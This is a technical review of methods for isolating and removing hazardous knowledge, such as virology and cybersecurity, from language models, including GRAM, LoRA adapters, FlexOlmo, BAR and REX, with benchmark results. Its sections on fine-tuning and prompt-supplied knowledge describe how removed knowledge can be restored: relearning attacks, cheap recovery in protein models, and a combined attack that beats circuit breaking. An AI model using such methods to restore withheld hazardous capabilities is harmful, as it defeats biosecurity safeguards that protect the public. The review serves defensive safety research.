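SGTM reserves part of a model for one subject, but a provider may have several kinds of specialist customer. A vaccine laboratory may need advanced virology but not offensive cybersecurity, while a security firm needs the reverse. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to serve them all from a single pretraining run. Each sensitive domain gets its own removable module, and the provider chooses which modules to keep in each deployment.

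### Access by capability

Companies that vet their users mostly grant access to a whole model. Roland and colleagues object that a user then gets either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. They prefer the security principle of least privilege, under which users get only the permissions their work requires.

Wybitul describes how such a system might set its permissions. Experts would break a dangerous project into pieces of knowledge and rate how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes. In one example, anyone may ask about basic pathogen biology, but users must pass an identity check to ask about CRISPR protocols and hold a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. This would make it harder to split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions, since those questions would need a certificate too. The checks would create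 extra work for honest users, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

Wybitul also sketched, but did not test, a way for modules to enforce the rules. The model would learn to switch on its virology module whenever it needed virology, and a separate system would then check the user's permissions. A user who tricked the model into leaving the module off would lose access to the knowledge inside it. GRAM is simpler because the provider chooses which modules are on before the user asks anything, so no system has to recognise a virology question. It is also coarser, since one module covers a whole domain.

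### One core and several modules

GRAM starts from an ordinary transformer without experts. Each layer has one large feed-forward block, the core, and one small block for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if the block is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in that order, the vaccine laboratory's model has m = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the public model has m = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Four switches give 16 capability profiles.

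The label on each text determines which modules take part in training, and the provider chooses which ones to use afterwards, so GRAM has no learned router. All domains share the attention layers and token embeddings, which train along with the core. GRAM therefore reserves no attention heads for particular domains, unlike SGTM.

Three settings control the training:

- *Auxiliary spread* applies to specialist text. The core and the matching module predict the text together, and the module always learns from it. The spread is the probability that the core learns from it too.
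- *Core robustness* applies to general text, from which the core always learns. It is the probability that one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns.
- *Auxiliary factor* is how often training draws specialist text, relative to that text's natural share of the data.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well each model predicts text, then convert the loss into a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model trained on all the data needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.95 corresponds to a compute penalty of 5% in the SGTM results. Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology is 2.9 after 60% of its training and 2.8 at the end. A model with a loss of 2.9 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. A model with a loss below 2.8 has a ratio above 1, which Roland and colleagues estimate by extending a curve fitted to the ordinary model's losses.

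A model with no relevant knowledge would have a ratio near 0. Filtered models score far above that because even a model trained without stories about aliens learns most of their words and sentence patterns from other text. In the experiment on sensitive domains, filtered models probably also score higher because the labels apply to whole datasets. An educational web page about viruses, for example, counts as general text rather than virology, so it stays in the filtered model's training data.

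Compute ratios can also make small differences in prediction look large. For example, if loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1, a ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss only about 5% higher than the all-data model's. The ratio doesn't measure how much worse the model would be at answering a virologist's questions.

### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. The model had 26 million parameters and a separate module for each of four topics: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The table gives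 average compute ratios over three training runs.

| Method | Other stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches filtering in every column. Fine-tuning on a few stories about the removed topics improved GRAM and filtering by the same amount, so GRAM's recovery doesn't indicate hidden knowledge. MaxEnt recovered almost completely. In one sample, a boy called Samuel wakes to a whirring noise outside his home. The GRAM model continued the story with a small alien when it had its alien module, and with tiny robots when it didn't.

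On the same stories, the choice of auxiliary spread trades isolation against competence. With the spread at 0, the core never learned from the four topics, and the ratio on removed topics was 0.69, lower than with filtering. But the ratio on other stories was only 0.90, so part of the drop was probably because the model was weaker overall. With the spread at 1, the core learned from every specialist story. The ratio rose to 0.97 on other stories and 1.04 on retained topics, but it also rose to 0.89 on removed topics, and to 0.97 on those topics after fine-tuning.

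Core robustness works best at moderate values. When it was 0, the modules were not trained on general stories, and switching one on lowered the ratio for those stories from 0.98 to 0.87. When it was 1, the core came to depend on a module being present, and removing them all lowered the ratio to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with a module on or with all of them removed.

Adding more modules did little harm. As the number of separate topics rose from 4 to 20, with the total amount of specialist text fixed, scores on retained topics stayed at about 0.9. Scores on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising modestly as each module had less text to learn from.

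### Four sensitive domains

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages and code. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private body of code, each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general text included ordinary scientific papers prepared in the same way as the specialist ones, so that a module couldn't gain an advantage just by learning what a paper looks like.

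GRAM and filtering had roughly equal compute ratios on general text, retained domains and removed domains. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five profiles, while GRAM needed one run for all five.

This is surprising, because GRAM didn't keep specialist data out of the core. The auxiliary spread was 0.5, so half of the specialist batches also updated the core, and training sampled specialist text at three or four times its natural share. Absorption may explain why the removal still worked, but Roland and colleagues didn't test this.

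A comparison of smaller models, at 200 million parameters, suggests that the match with filtering may not be exact. GRAM's removed domains had a ratio of 0.69. A base model that had seen no specialist text, which Roland and colleagues prepared for a comparison with LoRA adapters, scored 0.61. However, this base model was also slightly worse at general text, and each figure comes from a single run.

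The evidence on selectivity is weaker than the close match suggests. The score for general text is an average over web pages, code and papers, with no separate score for immunology or medicine. Removing virology is most likely to lower performance in these subjects, much as SGTM lowered performance in medicine, and GRAM might do so without changing the average much.

GRAM's clearest strength is restoring access to a removed domain. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, although no more than one module was ever active at a time during training. LoRA adapters lost performance when combined. A provider could also grant partial access by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number rose to 1, the virology ratio climbed steadily to about 0.98, and performance on general text didn't change.

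### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues then removed the labels from half of the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM trained the core and all the modules together on the unlabelled text, while filtering treated it as general text. With every module removed, GRAM's ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. This agrees with the SGTM results on unlabelled Spanish, and Roland and colleagues also attribute it to absorption.

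The result supports using GRAM where labels are incomplete, with two limits. First, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the width of an ordinary feed-forward block to 1.25% to get good performance. They tested only the version with all the modules removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether such small modules can give authorised users the full capability. Second, which labels were missing didn't depend on the content of the text. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology written for a general audience, and a module that has rarely seen such text in training may not absorb it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

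### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, with more training text for larger models. At each size, Roland and colleagues kept virology and removed the other three domains. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and for both methods the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. This is probably because a larger model trained on all the data learns more domain-specific facts, which a model trained without that data can't learn from general text.

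The ratio measures how far a model falls behind an all-data model of its own size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. Absolute performance is the relevant measure for a developer worried about what a public model can do.

The evidence is also weakest for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained three models per method at most sizes but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the retained domain was also well above the trend, which they attribute to a change in training procedure. They add up gradients from many small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM runs, gradients from general text mixed into the modules' updates and diluted what the modules learned about their own domains, so the researchers sampled specialist text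 more often to compensate. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the mixing but kept the extra specialist text, which made the virology module stronger than they intended.

A single-run check at 200 million parameters supports this account. The fix raised the ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed ones, from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly is therefore probably weak evidence about removal, but the 5-billion-parameter model and the smaller ones were trained slightly differently.

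### How much fine-tuning the removal survives

For the sensitive domains, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens from a removed domain, repeated up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. This is good evidence that GRAM does more than suppress knowledge of the removed domain.

However, the attack was small. Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of text in advance, so their result doesn't show how much text full recovery of GRAM would take. It therefore can't be compared directly with the result of Shilov and colleagues, who needed about 92 million biology tokens to fully restore the SGTM model's biology knowledge.

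The fixed amount of half a million tokens is about a fifth of the virology text that the smallest model would have trained on, but only about 0.2% of what the largest would have. For this reason alone, recovery should shrink as models get larger, as Roland and colleagues recognise. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes bypassing the protection as relatively harder and more expensive at larger scales, but the experiment didn't measure the cost of a successful attack.

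Since GRAM is designed to imitate filtering, tests of filtered models suggest an upper limit on how persistent its removal could be. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times more than the best safeguards added after training. To rule out guessing, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the full test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

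Results from models that predict protein sequences are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering worked better in larger models, which agrees with the GRAM results. But fine-tuning on sequences from the removed viral families restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest models.

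An attacker's success may depend largely on getting the right data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training text is a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. General virology text is easy to get, since Roland and colleagues took theirs from a public archive of papers. The unpublished or practical knowledge that a weapons project needs would be harder to obtain.

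### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model without a virology module can probably still use virology text included in its prompt, because removing the module leaves its general ability to read and reason intact. Roland and colleagues report no test of this for GRAM, but O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

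Circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal states on hazardous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. It failed when O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, and none of their defences worked against this combined attack.

O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage for hosted models, because a provider could filter hazardous biology out of the model and let only trusted users connect it to a database on the subject. This would be an alternative to GRAM, with the database replacing the module, and the provider could update the database without retraining the model. It may not be an equal substitute, though. Each test question had its answer in one short abstract, whereas an expert combines facts from many papers and often doesn't know in advance which ones to look up.

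A related objection is that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. When a reader raised this in an online discussion, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues replied that the developer of a hosted model could monitor what users supply and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. They added that a model that has to read millions of tokens of virology needs more computing than one that already knows the subject. Both points are fair, but the first relies on the kind of external safeguard that GRAM is supposed to back up, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, which nobody monitors. The second matters less as computing gets cheaper.

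### Overlapping subjects and later training

Roland and colleagues point out that a heavy overlap between dangerous and useful capabilities would defeat filtering too, because removing the dangerous ones would also remove too many useful ones. This answers the objection that GRAM is worse than filtering, but it remains doubtful whether either method can work for hazardous biology. Keeping the modules instead of deleting them avoids part of the problem, since a vetted immunologist could have the virology module switched on, but a member of the public with an ordinary medical question would still lack access.

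After pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions and then refine it with reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues did neither, and they don't know whether these steps would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the instruction examples included virology and training on them updated the whole model, some virology knowledge could end up in the core. A developer could route these updates by subject too. Ward and colleagues have shown that gradient routing can work during reinforcement learning, in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, but they used it to isolate a new unwanted behavior, not to preserve an existing separation.

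Anthropic collaborated on the research, but said in July 2026 that it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and wasn't sure it ever would. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have announced any production use. To adopt GRAM, developers would have to choose the sensitive domains before an expensive pretraining run, and Roland and colleagues expect that the added complexity could put them off.

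### Many small sources instead of a few domains

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (NULLs) applies a similar idea at a much finer scale. Its main experiment gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own set of removable neurons in a model with one billion parameters. Separate modules for every article would be far too large, so the articles share a pool of neurons. In each layer, 500 neurons are active for every text and another 8,000 form the pool. Each article has a fixed, randomly chosen set of 100 neurons from the pool, and two articles share only one or two on average.

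Unlike GRAM, NULLs lets every text update the shared neurons. An article's own neurons receive far fewer competing updates than the shared neurons, which are updated by every other article. They therefore learn the article's particular facts first, leaving the shared neurons little to learn from those facts. Facts that appear in many articles still build up in the shared neurons.

The researchers removed an article by switching off its neurons and switching on those of the most similar other article. The model then lost most facts that only the removed article contained and kept those that other articles also covered, much like a model retrained without the article. In a second experiment, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's neurons off, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never been trained on them. Fine-tuning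 reversed the effects of an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

NULLs suits a publisher who wants one book or article removed. It is less suitable for restricting virology, because thousands of articles repeat the subject's basic facts, and NULLs is designed to keep facts that many sources share. A developer could define all virology text as one source, as with the Harry Potter books, but would have to decide this before training, as GRAM also requires.

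Permanent deletion is also harder with a common pool. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to set an article's neurons to zero rather than just switch them off. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so deleting 100 articles would destroy about 72% of it (1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰), along with much of what the model had learned from the remaining articles.

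## Adapters and domain experts trained separately

GRAM trains its modules together with the rest of the model. A developer can instead train a model without the sensitive text first, then add a module for each sensitive subject, either a small adapter or a full-sized expert. Both kinds of module are easy to remove, but what the model can do without one depends mostly on what it learned before the module was added.

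### How a low-rank adapter works

Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying a vector x by a matrix of weights W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, which add a correction:

output = Wx + BAx

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% as many as W. The matrix A reduces x to 16 numbers, and B expands those into a correction with 4,096 numbers. Raising the rank lets the adapter learn more but adds weights.

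The developer removes the adapter by leaving out the term BAx. Because W never changed, this restores exactly the original model. Removal withholds only what the base model never learned, so to restrict what the model can do, the developer has to train the base model on filtered data.

Adapters therefore share two of filtering's drawbacks. The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining and needs accurate labels to filter them out. A developer who later decides to restrict toxicology can't do so by adding a toxicology adapter. Adapters can reduce the number of training runs, since one filtered base with four adapters could replace 16 separately filtered models if the adapters work in combination.

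### Adapters compared with GRAM

Roland and colleagues tested this two-step procedure alongside GRAM. They pretrained a base model on general text, froze it, and trained one adapter for each of the four sensitive domains, mixing in general text to protect the model's other abilities. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module, giving it a rank of about 128 at 800 million parameters. The adapters modified only the feed-forward layers, and both methods used the same total compute.

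At 800 million parameters, the adapters matched GRAM and filtering on removed domains, retained domains and resistance to relearning. Their results also stayed close to those of filtering at every size up to five billion parameters. The removal result is unsurprising, because the model with its adapters off is a filtered model. The more informative result is that an adapter trained briefly at the end learned a domain about as well as a model that had seen the domain throughout pretraining. However, Roland and colleagues acknowledge that having so little text per domain favours LoRA. An adapter might not have room for a much larger specialist literature.

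Roland and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract for an earlier version of the work that their modular method, GRAM, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In their July 2026 paper, they find the two comparable in the main setting, though GRAM still does better in some smaller experiments. The table gives compute ratios.

| Experiment | Method | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains |
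|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 26 million parameters | GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| | LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Sensitive domains, 200 million parameters | GRAM | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| | LoRA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

LoRA has the lower ratio on removed domains in both experiments, but it also does worse on general text, so part of its apparent advantage in removal probably comes from its being a weaker model. The 200-million-parameter figures come from single runs, with GRAM's gradient-mixing problem fixed.

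The type of module seems to matter little. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues also tried GRAM with low-rank modules and added small feed-forward blocks to a frozen base. Results depended much more on whether they trained the modules during or after pretraining than on the type of module.

Training the modules after the base model is a clear disadvantage when labels are missing. In the test with half the labels missing, LoRA removed the sensitive domains no better than filtering did, and much less thoroughly than GRAM, because the base model trains on unlabelled virology text before any virology adapter exists to absorb it.

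### Several adapters at once

GRAM also did better than LoRA when a user needed more than one domain. Combining GRAM's modules did not reduce performance, but the 800-million-parameter LoRA model did worse in every category with all four adapters on than with the virology adapter alone.

Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. Neither method trained its modules in these combinations. One possibility is that GRAM's core learns alongside its modules and can adjust to them, while a frozen base can't. A provider could avoid the problem by training a separate adapter for every combination of domains, but four domains would then need 15 adapters instead of four.

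*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger losses from combining adapters. The system gives each group of documents its own adapter and lets users draw only on the groups they have permission to see. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the finance officer's draws on payroll and supply costs.

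A separate retriever compares each query with samples from every group and selects the most relevant adapter. It excludes forbidden adapters first, so a poor choice can make the answer worse but can't give the user a forbidden adapter.

Fleshman and colleagues trained adapters for four ordinary open models on pages from 21 websites, then measured how well each model predicted the second half of a page from the first. The table gives perplexity (lower is better).

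| Base model | Best-matching adapter | Best-matching adapter, correct one blocked | Average of two best-matching adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

The pairs included the correct adapter more than 80% of the time. Even so, in three of the four models, averaging two adapters was worse than using a single wrong one.

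Blocking the correct adapter clearly makes predictions worse, but the results don't show how much the base model already knew. In the blocked condition the model used another website's adapter, which may itself have worsened predictions, and Fleshman and colleagues don't report scores for the base models alone. Each adapter was also trained on its pages ten times, so the low scores in the first column partly reflect memory of those pages.

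Separately trained adapters are a reasonable way to protect a hospital's private records, which the base model was never trained on. If a document has to be removed, the hospital can retrain one adapter without it and leave the others unchanged. Adapters would be a poor way to restrict virology, because an ordinary base model has already been trained on a good deal of public virology.

### Early domain experts

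Full-sized experts have more capacity than adapters, and researchers began assigning them to subjects before LoRA was used for access control. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. During training, each document's label determined which expert processed it. All the sources shared the attention layers and token embeddings.

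Gururangan and colleagues switched off each source's expert in turn and compared the result with a model trained from scratch without that source, a comparison that many later studies left out. On average, switching off an expert came fairly close to filtering its source out of the training data. Average perplexity on the affected source was 18.2 with its expert on, 28.5 with it off, and 30.6 for the model that had never trained on it.

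Medicine is the closest of the eight sources to virology, and the gap was wider there. Perplexity rose from 12.4 to 18.6 when the medical expert was turned off, compared with 21.9 for the model trained without medical papers. Removing the expert therefore raised perplexity only about two-thirds as much as filtering did. Some medical knowledge had probably reached the shared layers, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that, because of these layers, removing an expert can't guarantee complete forgetting. They didn't test relearning.

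DEMix also needs plenty of text for every expert. When Roland and colleagues tried it on children's stories, its compute ratio was only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics. Without a common core, each expert has to learn basic English by itself, even those with few stories to learn from.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama 2 7B, a model already trained on English text, and trained them separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then put the feed-forward layers of the copies and the original into one mixture-of-experts model, averaged the other weights, and trained the combined model on all the data.

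That last stage makes the experts harder to use for restriction, because training data from every subject can now update every part of the model. Routing also drifted from the original labels. School mathematics problems, for example, went largely to the code expert and the original Llama expert. Freezing the experts during joint training made almost no difference to average scores, so a developer could keep the experts' contents separate, but the shared layers would still learn from all the data.

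The experts' skills overlapped even before joint training. Training a copy of the model on mathematics raised its score on the programming test HumanEval from 12.8% to 25.0%, while training a copy on code raised it to 31.7%. If a developer left out the code expert, the mathematics expert might therefore still supply much of the programming ability. Sukhbaatar and colleagues wanted a stronger model and didn't test removing experts.

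### FlexOlmo: leaving out one owner's data

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed experts that can be left out of a shared model, so that organisations could contribute without handing over their data and withdraw later. Each organisation starts from the same public seven-billion-parameter model. It copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy on its private data, keeping the public expert and the attention layers frozen. This teaches each new expert to work with the public one, and so indirectly with the others.

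The owners can also build the router separately, each training only the row of router weights for its own expert. Combining the experts means stacking these rows, and leaving an expert out means deleting its layers and its row. Unlike with EMO, nobody has to work out after training which experts belong to a subject.

In the basic version, this removes every weight that the owner's data changed. An optional later step tunes the whole router on public text that resembles the private data, so the router may keep a slight trace of what that data was like. Apart from that trace, the remaining model should be no easier to retrain on the removed material than a model never trained on it, though Shi and colleagues didn't test this. The guarantee covers one owner's data, not a whole subject, because the public model and the other owners' experts may also contain knowledge of that subject.

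When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. This is good evidence that removal is selective but weak evidence that it is thorough, because the expert had added little to the model's news writing. The public model already scored 76.0 out of 100 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model, even though its training data had been filtered to exclude news. Another language model assigned these scores for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, which a model can learn from many kinds of text.

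Removing the mathematics expert would have been a more demanding test. The public model scored 8.2% on mathematics and the full model 48.5%, so a successful removal would have been easy to see. Removing only the code expert might have little effect on code scores. The public model scored 1.1% on code and the full model 17.2%, but the mathematics expert alone scored 15.8%, not far below the code expert's 21.0%. Shi and colleagues don't report removing either expert.

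They did test whether someone could extract the private text itself. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations closely matched the original. The rate was 0.7% with the mathematics expert included and 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on those documents. A low extraction rate shows that an owner's wording is rarely reproduced, but a model can still answer questions about a subject without reproducing any document about it.

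### BAR: separate experts after pretraining

FlexOlmo's frozen attention layers make it possible to remove an expert cleanly, but they proved too restrictive for teaching a model new behaviour. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) adapts the approach to post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and improves through reinforcement learning. Its method, BAR, trains separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety (mostly refusing harmful requests).

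With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above a model without tool-use training. Training the token embeddings and the output layer too raised the score to 46.4, because tool use relies on special tokens that were new to the original model. For reinforcement learning, Morrison and colleagues had to unfreeze the attention layers as well. They then averaged the changed shared layers across experts and trained a new router on a small sample of data from all the domains.

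They built the model up one expert at a time, so each row of the table shows roughly what the model can do without the experts listed below it. They didn't delete named experts from the finished model.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics expert added | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Code expert added | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
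| Tool-use expert added | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety expert added | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Tool use was the most cleanly separated skill, staying at or below its original level until its own expert was added. Mathematics and code started well above zero because the original model had already trained on some of both, and the mathematics expert improved performance on code further.

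The safety score had risen from 51.3 to 74.9 before the safety expert was added. The likely cause is the general instruction data that Morrison and colleagues mixed into every expert's training to protect its other abilities. A mathematics expert trained only on mathematical instructions scored 43.2 on safety, while one also trained on the general data scored 72.7. A developer trying to isolate virology would have to filter it out of any such general data too.

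Deleting an expert from the finished five-expert model would be less clean than the table suggests, because the averaged layers would still contain changes from that expert's training. The developer would need to average those layers again without that expert's changes and retrain the router. That would take fairly little compute, since Morrison and colleagues trained the router on only 5% of the instruction data, but BAR's experts can't simply be switched off. They didn't test how quickly a model without one of the experts could relearn that expert's domain.

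## REX: moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory designed REX (relocating into removable experts) for developers whose finished model has already learned virology, for example. Existing methods don't help them, because FlexOlmo and BAR require developers to decide what an expert will learn before training it, and SGTM and GRAM start at the beginning of pretraining. REX adds new experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model, trains the model to use them for hazardous text, and then deletes them. The training is short, at most about 270 million tokens for biology and 12 million for cybersecurity.

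### Choosing the experts to copy

The new experts start as copies of existing ones. To choose which experts to copy, REX computes for each expert i

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens in each kind of text for which the router selects the expert. Suppose the router selects one expert for 30% of the tokens in both kinds of text, and another for 12% of hazardous tokens and 4% of general ones. The first has a Δ of zero and the second a Δ of 8 points, so REX prefers the second, even though hazardous text uses the first more. The subtraction helps REX avoid the generalist experts that almost every subject relies on.

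In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest Δ, along with the router weight rows that score them. It then weakens the originals by multiplying their weights by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the experiment. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens. According to Jin and colleagues, setting the originals' weights to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

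### Separating the two kinds of text

REX then trains the model on a mixture of hazardous and general text, with different rules for each.

| Training text | Experts the router can choose | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | New experts and router |
| General | Original experts only | Original experts and router |

The attention layers, token embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. On general text, REX sets the new experts' scores to minus infinity before the router selects experts, so the original experts must process this text without the new ones. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade, because nothing in this training maintains it.

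Two extra losses train the router. Let z̄ be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts. The *mass loss* is

λₕ · max(0, τₕ − z̄) on hazardous text

λₛ · max(0, z̄ − τₛ) on general text

On Qwen3.5, the floor τₕ is 0.75 and its weight λₕ is 6, while the ceiling τₛ is 0.02 and its weight λₛ is 1. If the new experts receive half of the router's weight on a batch of hazardous text, the loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 1.5. If they receive 12% on general text, the loss is 1 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.10.

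The mass loss can't keep a new expert out of the top eight, because an expert can be among them and still receive very little weight. The *rank loss* deals with this on general text:

average of max(0, δ − (s_K − h_max))

Here s_K is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, h_max is the highest score among the new ones, and δ is a margin of 0.1. If s_K is 1.00 and h_max is 0.95, the loss is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. This loss matters because the version for authorised users does not block the new experts, and general text should still go to the original ones.

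The router learned much of this division. The new experts' share of its weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% on hazardous biology text, and from 15–22% to 35–47% on cybersecurity text. The router was less successful at keeping general text away from the new experts. In the biology experiment on Intern-S2, they still received 20% of its weight on general text, ten times the ceiling.

The word "relocating" fits some of the experiments better than others. In four of the six, including the biology experiment on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero during this stage, so hazardous text trained only the router. The new experts remained copies of existing ones, apart from a little random noise. They held only what the original experts had learned in ordinary pretraining, and no further hazardous knowledge moved into them.

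### Deleting the experts and cleaning up

REX next deletes the new experts and their router rows. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in layers that the training never changed. REX therefore applies a light pass of RMU, the unlearning method that pushes internal states on hazardous text towards a random direction. This pass changes only the feed-forward weights in three fairly early layers.

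The developer keeps the deleted experts and reattaches them before any further training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. After training the whole model, the developer deletes them again. One training run therefore produces both a full model for authorised users and a stripped model for the public.

### Models, data and rival methods

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The first two have 256 routed experts in each layer, and Gemma has 128, and all three use eight per token. The general text was educational web pages, and the hazardous text was the biology and cybersecurity collections released with WMDP.

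These collections cover the two tests unevenly. *SHRED* (2026) reports that 92.9% of the correct answers in WMDP's biology part share a longer keyword with the biology collection, compared with 46.1% for cybersecurity, and that many of the matches are coincidental. A method that lowers the cybersecurity score to near chance must therefore affect more than the facts in the cybersecurity collection.

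Of the nine unlearning methods in the comparison, only RMU and PDU removed much hazardous knowledge on Qwen3.5 biology without ruining the model's general ability. Their WMDP scores were 44.1% and 47.8%. Two other methods ruined general ability, and the remaining five left the WMDP score above 76%. PDU trains the model to give flat, uninformative predictions on hazardous text while limiting the error on general text. The comparison leaves out methods designed for MoE models, such as SEUF, and methods designed to withstand tampering.

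### What deletion and RMU each contribute

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores before any further fine-tuning. Guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

RMU accounts for most of the immediate drop. On Qwen3.5, deletion alone lowers the score by 20 points, RMU alone by 42, and the two together by 51. Deletion alone has the least effect on Gemma, which keeps about five-sixths of its margin over chance.

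Jin and colleagues emphasise the larger drop from removing the new experts after the RMU pass, when Qwen3.5's score falls by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%. They conclude that these experts store the hazardous knowledge. But removing the same experts before the RMU pass lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%, so the remaining weights evidently held much of the same knowledge until RMU disrupted it. RMU was not applied to the new experts, so reattaching them probably gives the model a way around the damage. The experts therefore work very well as a switch, but the 48.4-point drop overstates how much of the knowledge was stored only in them.

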